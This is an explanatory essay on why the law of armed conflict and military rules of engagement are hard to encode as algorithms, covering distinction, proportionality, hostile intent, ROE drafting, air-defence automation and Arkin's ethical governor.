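# Why rules of engagement, discrimination and proportionality are hard to turn into algorithms

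## The rules that govern an attack, and what an algorithm would need from them

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how much incidental harm to civilians they may accept. Most of these limits come from the principles of distinction (called discrimination in older ethical writing), proportionality, and precautions in attack. Each side also issues its own rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from a military or political authority about when, where, against whom and how its troops may use force.

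Lawyers and officers wrote these rules for other people to apply. Militaries now also use weapons that select targets from sensor readings, and software that finds and ranks targets for a commander. Anyone who builds or approves such a system needs to know which parts of the rules a machine could apply and what someone would have to specify first. Much of this depends on the rules' exact wording.

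### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main written source of the rules on attack is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers international armed conflicts. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. This applies to defenders too, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

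The treaty defines civilians by exclusion, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few associated groups, such as certain militias. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase the treaty does not define. Combatants can also gain protection under Article 41, which prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person does not attempt a hostile act or try to escape.

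Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore change from a military objective to a civilian object from one day to the next.

Both definitions come with a rule for unclear cases. A person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. If it is doubtful whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither article fixes how much doubt triggers the presumption, and a programmer would need that threshold from the start.

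The principle of proportionality can forbid an attack even on a proper military objective. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm (death, injury, damage to civilian objects, or some mixture of these) that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" place the judgement before the attack. An attack is therefore not unlawful merely because it causes more harm than anyone could have foreseen, and one that should have been expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if little harm results. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, interprets "concrete and direct" in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025.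 On its reading, the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", and lawyers dispute how to apply the word.

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into positive duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental civilian harm, or at least minimise it. If several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. They must give civilians effective advance warning of any attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after the order to attack, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would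 be excessive.

Much depends on what "feasible" means, and several states declared their own interpretations when they joined the treaty. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reprints these declarations in its treaty database. Algeria interprets the word in light of the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Belgium adds that the circumstances include both military and humanitarian considerations. Australia and Belgium also declared that they measure military advantage over the attack as a whole, and Australia counts the security of its own attacking forces as part of that advantage. Two states applying the same treaty text may therefore measure different quantities.

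### States outside the treaty

The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024) lists 174 parties to the protocol as of June 2024, and there were 175 a year later. Several states with large or busy armed forces are not parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey did not sign.

The core rules apply to these states through customary international law instead, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law and needs no signature. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, concluded that state practice makes proportionality binding in international conflicts and in non-international ones, including civil wars, which the protocol mostly does not cover. The study lists distinction and precautions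 as custom too. The chapter also records that France voted against Article 51 at the conference that adopted the protocol, objecting that the "very complexity" of its fifth paragraph, which contains the proportionality rule, would hamper defence against an invader. France later ratified the protocol without a reservation on the point.

The ICRC is not a legislature, so the weight its study deserves is open to question. *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022) collected citations to the study in statements of state positions, court judgments and the work of other influential bodies, and found that these sources increasingly treat it as highly authoritative. The United States has moved towards the treaty's position on people and objects whose status is in doubt, though it has not joined the treaty. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War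 Manual* announced revised guidance on deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the earlier manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, while the new one requires decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### Rules of engagement

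ROE are different because they are orders, and each side writes its own. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, quotes the official US definition of ROE as directives from a competent military authority that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces will begin or continue combat with forces they encounter. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes them more plainly as directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. The organisation was responding to a complaint by the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about "stupid rules of engagement", part of a long political argument over how strict such orders should be.

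ROE may be stricter than the law but not more permissive. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, a text for US soldiers and Marines, requires them to obey both the law and any further restrictions in the ROE. A commander may, for instance, forbid all air strikes within some distance of a hospital, although the law would allow a few of them. ROE must always comply with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch points out, so an order cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

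Properly drafted rules of engagement (ROE) permit only attacks that the law also permits. An algorithm still has to check each attack against both the ROE and the law, because drafters write ROE before they know the facts of a given strike. For example, an order that permits attacks on rocket launchers in general does not settle whether the harm from hitting one particular launcher would be excessive.

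Few of the actual rules are public. The standing US rules of engagement (ROE) are secret, and the *Operational Law Handbook* warns that its own chapter is no substitute for them. NATO also restricts its manual. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a public alternative, drafted by officers, one of them retired, from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces. Even with full access, turning law into orders is hard. Carswell, a former military lawyer who became the ICRC's senior delegate to the US and Canadian armed forces, wrote that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent guidance and ROE, and he was writing about guidance for human readers.

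### Rules, standards and algorithmic specification

Legal theory distinguishes rules from standards, and rules are easier to mechanise. A rule, such as a 50 km/h speed limit in town, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard, such as a requirement to drive reasonably, leaves it to judgement in each case. A speed camera can enforce the limit because the result follows from measuring a car's speed and comparing it with 50 km/h. A better camera could also record facts about the car, the rain and the school across the road, but it could not enforce the standard until somebody had decided which facts count and how they combine.

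Rules are convenient, but they produce errors in unusual cases. A 50 km/h limit prohibits driving at 55 on an empty road in perfect weather but allows driving at 48 on ice. Anyone who replaces a standard with a rule chooses which errors of this kind to accept.

An algorithmic specification is a statement of a rule in which every term has a test that a machine can carry out. It needs three things:

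- Measurable inputs. Each term must correspond to something that a sensor, a database or a person at a keyboard can supply.
- A decision procedure. There must be a method that gets from any combination of inputs to a result, including combinations that nobody thought of.
- A fixed output. The same inputs must always yield the same answer, such as "permitted", "forbidden" or "refer to the commander". The last of these is perfectly definite as an output, although it hands the hard part back to a person.

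The law of attack mixes rules and standards, sometimes in one sentence. Article 42, which forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, comes close to being a rule, with an exception for airborne troops that is itself fairly crisp. (A machine would still have to recognise the distress.) Other terms would need far more from whoever writes the specification:

| Term in the treaty | What a specification would have to add |
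| --- | --- |
| "direct part in hostilities" (Article 51) | Observable signs of the conduct, and the moments when it starts and ends |
| "in case of doubt" (Articles 50 and 52) | A level of confidence below which the presumption holds |
| "everything feasible" (Article 57) | A list of checks, and a limit on the time and risk to spend on them |
| "excessive" (Articles 51 and 57) | A way to compare civilian harm with military advantage, and a point at which the harm becomes too much |

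The ICRC doubts that anyone can fill such gaps completely. In its view, the definitions of a combatant and of a military objective require assessments that depend on context and values and that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The ICRC is a party to the debate, since it is campaigning for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, but its view is not isolated. In 2022, 70 states issued a joint statement at the United Nations on the need for human judgement and control in the use of such weapons. The word "entirely" matters because the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out certain technical tasks within these assessments, and the practical argument is about which tasks those are.

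### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The requirements for a specification depend on the machine that will use it. The ICRC and a number of states define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors detect features such as heat, shape, movement and radar signals, and it strikes whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor features that represents a target. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it covers land mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It doesn't cover a missile that only locks on to a target chosen by its operator.

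A decision-support system finds, ranks or assesses possible targets but applies no force itself, and a person decides on the attack. The ICRC's report on the challenges of contemporary conflicts treats these systems separately from autonomous weapons and describes them as using artificial intelligence to inform decisions on whom or what to attack and how.

For an autonomous weapon, somebody must settle every term of the rules in advance. The user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must therefore judge, at activation, whether all possible strikes would be lawful across the entire area and period in which the weapon is active. It also treats activation as the start of the "attack", though this is disputed. A decision-support system needs less settled in advance. Its output may be a probability, a ranking or an estimate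 of deaths, and at least on paper, the person who reads it still applies the legal standard.

### The launcher beside the apartment block

In an invented case that illustrates these demands, a rocket launcher stands beside an apartment block. In the surrounding district, 1,000 adults are under surveillance, and 20 of them are fighters. The attacker's staff expect a strike on the launcher to kill four civilians.

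The launcher tests the rules on objects and the weighing of harm against advantage. The watched adults test the rules on persons, since 980 of them are not fighters and nobody has labelled the other 20. The enemy may have broken the law by parking the launcher there. Article 58 requires each side to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, as far as feasible, and Article 51 forbids using civilians as a shield. Under Article 51, such violations do not release the attacker from any duty towards the residents.

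Article 57 sets most of the order in which an attacker must answer the questions. The attacker must minimise harm before judging whether it is excessive, so a strike that kills four people can be unlawful even where four deaths would not be excessive, if a feasible change of weapon or timing would have spared them. The ROE have no fixed place in the order, but it makes sense to consult them once the attacker knows what the target is.

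1. Is the object really a rocket launcher, and does it meet both parts of the test in Article 52 at this moment?
2. Which of the people in reach of the strike are fighters and which are civilians? Is any civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and has any fighter surrendered or been disabled by wounds?
3. How much doubt remains on either count, and what further checking is feasible before the launcher fires or drives off?
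4. Do the ROE allow this unit to strike this target, in this place, with this weapon, and whose approval do they require?
5. Would a different weapon, angle or hour reduce the civilian harm, or would another target offer a similar advantage with less danger to civilians?
6. With the means now chosen, are four deaths still the right estimate, and what injuries and damage to the building come on top?
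7. What concrete and direct military advantage does the attacker anticipate from destroying the launcher?
8. Is the expected harm excessive in relation to that advantage?
9. Do the circumstances permit a warning to the residents?
10. Has anything come to light since the decision that obliges the attacker to cancel or suspend the strike?

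## How rules of engagement are made and why soldiers find them vague

Several headquarters in turn write the ROE that determine whether soldiers may strike the launcher beside the apartment block. The soldier at the end of the chain usually sees only a summary, and soldiers have long complained that it is vague. A programmer encoding ROE would start from the same text, so it matters whether the vagueness is a drafting fault or something the drafters need.

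### From the president to the pocket card

The United States has published a good deal about how it makes rules of engagement. The base document is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues. The current version dates from June 2005 and covers US military operations abroad, from peacekeeping to war. The main unclassified part, which the *Operational Law Handbook* reprints, deals mostly with self-defence.

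Commanders adapt the standing rules to a mission by adding "supplemental measures". Some need approval from the president, the secretary of defense or a combatant commander (the four-star officer who runs operations in one region of the world), and these generally permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits. Lower commanders can only add restrictions.

The *Operational Law Handbook* gives an example of how one such restriction is added. A combatant commander receives the rules from Washington, adds some measures and sends the result to a task force commander. These rules don't restrict unobserved indirect fire, which is artillery or mortar fire that nobody watches land. The task force commander wants less of it, so he or she adds a restriction and passes the longer text to the troops. The secretary must be told of the change because it makes approved rules stricter. Mark Martins,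 a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, wrote that as many as nine subordinate levels amplify the standing rules, a figure quoted in Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*.

The commander at each level is responsible for the ROE, but a planning cell usually writes them, led by operations officers with help from a military lawyer. Cole and colleagues recommend this arrangement to any country and divide the work into steps. The drafters analyse the mission, list its tasks and look up the ROE already in force. They then choose numbered rules from a menu. Every set must cover self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, and in an armed conflict it must also cover targets and neutrals. Many rules on the menu contain the word "SPECIFY" where the drafter must add details. For target identification, the drafter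 can require visual identification or accept some number and combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, radio intercepts and flight path. Finally, the cell checks the draft against the tasks and seeks approval. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, published by the US Naval War College, is another public guide for drafters of national and multinational ROE.

The American standing rules and the Sanremo menu differ in how they treat actions they do not mention. Under the American rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved. Cole and colleagues chose the opposite default for the Sanremo menu, so a commander whose ROE do not mention an action must assume no authority for it outside self-defence. A program would have to identify which system applied before it could interpret an omission.

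Troops get a pocket card. The model card for armed conflict by Cole and colleagues opens with a statement in capitals that nothing in the ROE limits the soldier's right of self-defence. It permits force in response to a "hostile act or hostile intent", without defining either, and requires a warning first if there is time. It leaves a blank for the forces and objects that the soldier may attack. Its only line on incidental harm to civilians is an instruction to minimise it. It doesn't state the proportionality test, which is covered only by a general order on the back to comply with the law of armed conflict.

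The *Operational Law Handbook* says that a soldier in a crisis will not be able to consult the card and must rely on principles learned in training.

### Politics, publicity and strategy

Governments use ROE to avoid escalation, hold alliances together, limit bad publicity and pursue a strategy for winning. Much of the text comes from these aims rather than from the law, and each aim shapes it differently.

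Some rules restrict where forces may go and what gestures they may make, for fear of escalation. Cole and colleagues give a sample exchange from an invented operation against smuggling at sea, in which the commander asks for two new rules. Higher authority permits deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, but refuses permission to enter the territorial sea of a state called Bravo because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. The refusal depends on the diplomacy, not on the smugglers or the ships, so it could change on the day the diplomacy ends. Other rules on the menu forbid exercises near a potential adversary, or aiming weapons in its direction. Such exercises are lawful, but the other side might see them as provocation.

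Coalitions add national caveats, which are limits that a government places on its own troops in a joint force. Cole and colleagues illustrate them with a sample matrix for four navies that are stopping and searching ships together:

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With permission |
| Fire warning shots | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
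| Fire to disable a ship without sinking it | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Search and detain people | With permission | No | No | With permission |
| Board a ship whose crew cooperates | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship whose crew does not comply | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board against opposition | No | No | No | Only if the threat of resistance is low |

A planner who wants to board any vessel has only one navy to send. ROE are lawful commands in some countries and guidance in others. American troops in a coalition may have to follow the coalition's ROE for the mission while keeping their own national rules for self-defence, and the *Operational Law Handbook* says the line between the two is not always clear.

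Publicity works differently, because the concern is how an attack will look to people who are nowhere near it. The *Operational Law Handbook* lists media coverage among the influences on ROE and accepts that drafters may put certain targets or weapons off limits to sway world opinion. A commander who dreads the next day's news can also use an option that Cole and colleagues describe and prohibit any attack that is likely to kill children, even if the law would allow it. (Limits on the number of expected deaths work in a similar way and get a section of their own.)

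In the best-known American case, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive in July 2009 that restricted air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds for strategic reasons. He was fighting an insurgency and reasoned that civilian deaths turned the population against his troops, so even a lawful strike could make defeat more likely. The published version left out the exact conditions for such strikes. McChrystal also wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and expected his troops to absorb his intent.

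Civilian casualties from air power fell in that period. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on Military.com, a news site for service members, cites US military analysis that attributes the fall partly to the directive and commanders' emphasis on it. Because the wording and the emphasis came together, it is hard to separate the effect of the wording.

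McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, replaced the directive in August 2010. The new one required the commander who approved a strike to determine first that no civilians were present, with exceptions that the public version again omitted. It also prohibited subordinate commanders from tightening the rules without Petraeus's approval. Otherwise, every headquarters could add restrictions, and the troops at the bottom would have to follow all of them.

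One rule can serve several aims. A ban on bombing houses may protect peace talks, keep ruined homes off the news and preserve a village's goodwill. Readers cannot tell from the rule alone which of these aims it serves, which matters when someone wants an exception. Bombing an abandoned house may lose little goodwill but still lead to damaging news coverage.

### The American turn against "stupid rules of engagement"

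On 30 September 2025, Pete Hegseth addressed most of the US military's generals, admirals and senior enlisted leaders at Quantico, Virginia. He promised to replace "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" with "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters", according to Just Security. *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (Defense News, 2026) quotes him as saying "No stupid rules of engagement" at a briefing on the war with Iran on 2 March 2026. The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*, which is strongly hostile to him, interprets the remark as an admission that he does not care about rules of engagement at all.

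The public record shows a change of attitude more clearly than a change in the text of the rules. *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech* (Olay, 2025), the Pentagon's own report on Quantico, describes ten new directives aimed at the department's people and culture. According to Just Security, the standing rules had last been updated in 2005. At the March briefing, Hegseth also said that US forces were fighting with "maximum authorities". In ROE terms, that would most naturally mean that Washington has released measures it normally reserves, or has let lower commanders approve more themselves. Either step would change who can approve actions without changing the definitions. The ROE for the Iran campaign are not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

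In another sign of the shift, a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). The US absence is evidence about policy, but it does not establish what any ROE now contain.

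Just Security objects that Hegseth treats ROE as purely policy, when they also include legal limits that no policy change can loosen. Soldiers who hear that their ROE are stupid may not know which rules on the card are required by law. Hegseth's defenders can reply that cautious officers have added restrictions the law never required, and the sample texts above show how easily that happens.

Hegseth's complaint, though, is about strictness, which is a different problem from vagueness. According to the Military.com article, some ROE fail because they are ambiguous, regardless of how strict they are. An order to use every available weapon against anyone who shows hostile intent would be very permissive, but a soldier would still have to work out who was showing it.

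### Hostile intent

Under the standing rules, US forces may attack people on the basis of status or conduct. If the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or disabled by sickness or wounds. Troops may use force in self-defence against anyone else who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack, or force used directly to impede the mission. Hostile intent is a threat to do either imminently. When enemies wear no uniform, a great many decisions depend on judging hostile intent.

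The judgement then depends on what "imminent" means, and the standing rules give no distance, speed or number of seconds for it. They call for an assessment of "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time", at any level of command, and add that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". "Imminent" is therefore a very open standard, in the sense used in the previous section.

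Cole and colleagues come closer to a test by requiring both a capability and an intention to attack. They list signs of intention, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, lighting up a ship with radar or ignoring a warning, but they also state that no checklist of such signs is conclusive. For example, a driver who ignores a shouted warning may be a bomber, but he may also be deaf, frightened or unable to understand English.

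Troops can gather more evidence of a driver's intent before deciding whether he is a threat. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes checkpoints where signs, loudspeakers, barriers, tyre strips and lasers slow each vehicle, and the driver's reaction to each gives a clue to his intent. American doctrine calls this escalation of force. It works best at a fixed checkpoint, where soldiers can arrange the ground in advance, and much less well for a convoy on an open road. Soldiers must still judge how many ignored signals add up to a threat.

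Reading self-defence too broadly or too narrowly has put lives at risk. Gaston (2017), in a study published by the Global Public Policy Institute, quotes an investigator who called the American use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2012. Gaston adds that other military studies reached similar findings. Most European armies derive self-defence from domestic criminal law and read it more narrowly. A British soldier told Gaston that the narrow reading created a much higher risk of troops "going home in bodybags". It can also stop troops from protecting civilians against an indirect threat. Governments can authorise more force through mission ROE, though Gaston thinks this only partly makes up for the narrower reading.

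After a suicide bomber wrecked the US embassy in Beirut in April 1983, US Marines in the peacekeeping force there worked under two sets of rules, only one of which spelled out a hostile act. Marines guarding embassy staff received a new blue card, under which an attempt to drive through a barrier counted as a hostile act. Marines at the airport kept an older white card, which forbade them to chamber a round without an officer's order unless they had to act in immediate self-defence. On 23 October another suicide bomber drove a truck past airport sentries who had no magazines in their rifles and into the Marines' headquarters, killing 241 American service members.

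A Defense Department commission under Admiral Robert Long found that the two sets of rules had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for a terrorist attack. Even with a better card, guards probably could not have stopped a speeding truck in the few seconds available. Still, the blue card shows that it was possible to write an observable test for a threat that had already occurred once, though the test would have been of little use against a bomber who walked up to the barrier and stopped.

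Self-defence also overrides the rest of the ROE. Under the American standing rules, no restriction on a mission limits a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, and McChrystal's directive contained a similar exception. An algorithm that encoded only a precise ban on air strikes against houses would therefore misstate the rule. The ban has an imprecise exception, which applies whenever a commander judges that the unit faces hostile intent and has no other way to counter it.

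*Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, says that many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers don't fully understand the self-defence override. It blames "definitional imprecision" in the standing rules and other texts. In its view, many have wrongly come to believe that self-defence is the legal basis for the force they use in combat. The word "proportionality" adds to the confusion because it means using no more force than it takes to respond decisively to a threat in self-defence, but comparing civilian harm with military advantage in the law on attacks. The standing rules contain a note against confusing the two.

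### What soldiers miss

Even if soldiers could read the full ROE, they would not learn the reasons for them. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises drafters to leave out strategy, tactics and restatements of the law, and to avoid heavily qualified language. This is sensible advice for keeping the text short, but it also removes what a soldier would need in a case the drafters did not foresee. The standing rules include an enclosure on supplemental measures that is meant to give commanders enough of the underlying policy to handle unforeseen situations, but little of that policy appears on a soldier's card. According to Just Security, nobody justifies, defends or explains the ROE at the lowest levels.

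The text also keeps changing. In the first days of an operation, new ROE messages can arrive so often that the *Operational Law Handbook* tells military lawyers to check the message traffic periodically in case they have missed one. It suggests printing each new version of the cards on a different colour of paper and destroying the old ones, or dating every card. A computer could keep track of versions far better than cards can, but it would need a reliable feed of changes from every headquarters in the chain, including those that amended the rules by word of mouth.

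Militaries keep most of the text of their ROE secret for a good reason. An enemy who knew exactly what counted as hostile intent could stay just short of it until the moment of attack. But this means that junior officers seldom see the full ROE they must obey, and ordinary troops almost never do. They cannot look up a word they are unsure of, and neither can their families, journalists or most outside lawyers when a shooting goes wrong.

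Survey evidence on whether soldiers find ROE vague is indirect. In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Although the respondents reported that they had received ethics training, 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. But the question was about ethical situations in general, so the answers do not separate cases where the ROE were unclear from cases where they were clear but painful to follow. Because the survey had no untrained group for comparison, it also cannot show how much the training helped.

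### Useful vagueness or poor drafting

Drafters have a good reason to leave "hostile intent" loosely defined. Suppose a commander replaced it with an order to fire on any vehicle that passes a sign 50 metres from the checkpoint. The order would be clear, but soldiers following it would kill a family whose brakes had failed, and a bomber who knew the rule could park at 60 metres and wait for a patrol. The standing rules describe ROE as a tool that can never substitute for a commander's sound judgement, and McChrystal took much the same view of his own directive.

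The idea that vague wording also helps allies to agree is plausible but less convincing. Governments that define self-defence differently can all sign a text that does not define it, but Cole and colleagues deal with the same disagreements by other means. Each government picks its own rules from their menu, whose options are often inconsistent with one another, and the matrix shows who may do what. They consider it critical that allies share this information with the force commander, but not that they agree on every rule. A coalition can therefore be quite precise about its differences if its members are willing to disclose them.

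In 1994 Martins blamed the way the US military taught ROE. He argued that it relied too heavily on a legislative model, in which lawyers write a text and soldiers are supposed to interpret and apply it like a statute, which people under fire cannot do. He proposed a training model instead, with a few standing rules for every soldier and repeated practice in realistic scenarios until the right response became a habit. He summarized the rules as RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect with deadly force only human life and property that the commander has designated.

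The army has adopted at least some of this approach. *Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, a 1995 list of practice situations, distinguishes between a large crowd that appears jubilant, one that appears angry and one whose intentions are unknown. It also distinguishes between rocks from an unknown location and rocks thrown by an observed person. In the exercises that the *Operational Law Handbook* recommends, a squad operates a roadblock while role players move from verbal abuse to spitting, then blows, and finally a knife or a gun.

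Poor drafting is part of the problem. The main text of the 2005 standing rules assigns the numbers 100 to 599 to the measures that let commanders limit the use of force, but an enclosure assigns 200 to 699 to the measures open to other commanders. In Cole and colleagues' sample exchange about smuggling, the reply announces that rule 20C is authorised, then authorises rule 20D two lines later. Rule 20C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, while 20D permits it only to counter force used against the mission. The model card's statement that nothing in the ROE limits self-defence is untrue wherever a commander has limited individual self-defence, which both the menu and the American standing rules allow. A careful editor could fix all of these errors. Human readers probably guess what the drafters meant, but a program would need somebody to correct the text first.

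Drafters knowingly left "hostile intent" open to interpretation. Training fills in the meaning, sometimes in ways that differ from the text. The *Operational Law Handbook* suggests teaching soldiers that an immediate threat of death or serious injury is the type of hostile intent that justifies deadly force, and it acknowledges that this is "not specifically in the ROE". The standing rules cover imminent threats, which need not be immediate. Soldiers taught this narrower version may therefore hold their fire where the written rule would let them shoot, while a unit with a different instructor may not. A programmer who encoded the written definition would produce a rule that neither unit had practised.

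Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School argued in a 2016 briefing for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, that militaries could protect civilians better without endangering their troops if they clarified the rule on hostile intent and applied it better. That is probably right for recurring situations such as checkpoints, where the army has many past cases to learn from. An army could test how far it holds elsewhere by showing the same filmed encounters to soldiers from several units, before and after training, and counting how often they agree on whether to fire. If trained soldiers mostly agreed, they would be following a common rule that someone could try to write down. If they did not, a machine's designer would have to choose between their answers, and the commander who issued the ROE would need to know which answer the designer had chosen.

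## Writing rules of engagement as machine instructions

"Hostile intent" is probably the hardest phrase in the ROE to encode, but a computer can apply other rules well. The ROE for the launcher strike might forbid attacks west of a river, before six in the morning, with any bomb heavier than 250 kilograms, or within 300 metres of a building on a list of hospitals and mosques. A computer can check each of these rules by comparing a position, time, weight or distance with a set limit.

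As with a speed limit, the machine only has to take a measurement to follow these rules. A staff officer has already decided that a certain building is a hospital and that 300 metres is a sensible margin. Testers can also check every boundary before the mission. Most of the remaining errors are in the data. The list may omit a clinic that opened last week, or a mistyped coordinate may make the machine protect an empty field.

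### Settings in air-defence systems

In air defence, militaries have gone well beyond zones and lists. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy group ARI, names several weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. They include Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, and the Aegis and Patriot missile systems.

The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Operators sort these targets, or tracks, with rules they call doctrine. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived a radar-sharing network for Aegis and other ships, defines doctrine as logic applied to data about a track, including its velocity, its position relative to borders and airways, and its replies to identification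 friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An operator enters the doctrine at one console, and every ship in the network applies it identically. A hypothetical rule might classify a track as hostile if it is flying towards the ship faster than 500 knots, is outside all civil airways, and does not answer the IFF query.

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can operate in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Hawley describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing even in automatic mode.

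Trsek, a US Air Force officer who had flown F-15 fighters, argued in *Cutting the Cord* (2014) that the rules for much of air combat are ready to be written as machine instructions. He pointed out that pilots already fire at aircraft more than 20 miles away, identified only from electronic data such as heading, altitude, closing speed, IFF codes and point of origin. A machine cannot "feel threatened", so somebody would have to define hostile intent in terms of such data. He thought this was readily achievable for air combat and for planned strikes on objects such as tanks and buildings. Commanders would set a required confidence level for each type of target, and a weapon that could not reach that level would not fire.

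Trsek supported the argument with two disasters. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Witnesses disagreed about whether the airliner had been descending, but Aegis had recorded a steady climb. In 1994 two F-15 pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and killed all 26 people on board. Trsek conceded that a machine might have made the same mistake, because external fuel tanks make a Black Hawk look like an armed Hind. Both cases are good evidence of human error but weaker evidence for encoding the rules, because they do not show how many real attackers a more cautious threshold would have let through.

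### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype that applied the law of war and a mission's ROE to attacks on the ground. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block any lethal action.

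The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. The record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active on this mission and what it means in ordinary words. It also contains a logical formula, which for a ban on attacking cultural property is "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". The governor keeps rules from the law of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. It keeps the mission's ROE in short-term memory, which staff can rewrite for each operation.

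When the control software proposes to fire, the governor runs a series of checks:

1. It takes the target's class, such as combatant, and the sensors' certainty about that class, written λ. It compares λ with a threshold τ that somebody set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the drone may not fire, though it may move to get a better view.
2. It converts sensor data and maps into true-or-false statements, such as "target within kill zone".
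3. It tests every active prohibition against these statements. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the shot and reports the reason.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, it also blocks the shot.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would do an acceptable amount of harm, and permits the shot only if it finds them.

The search begins with the most effective weapon. It considers every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. It then selects the point with the least harm and compares that harm with a table of how much collateral damage is allowed at each of five levels of military necessity. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows a low amount, and level 5 allows even a high amount. If the harm is too great, the search moves to a less effective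 weapon, and if no weapon passes, the drone does not fire. Arkin and his colleagues called the values in the table purely hypothetical.

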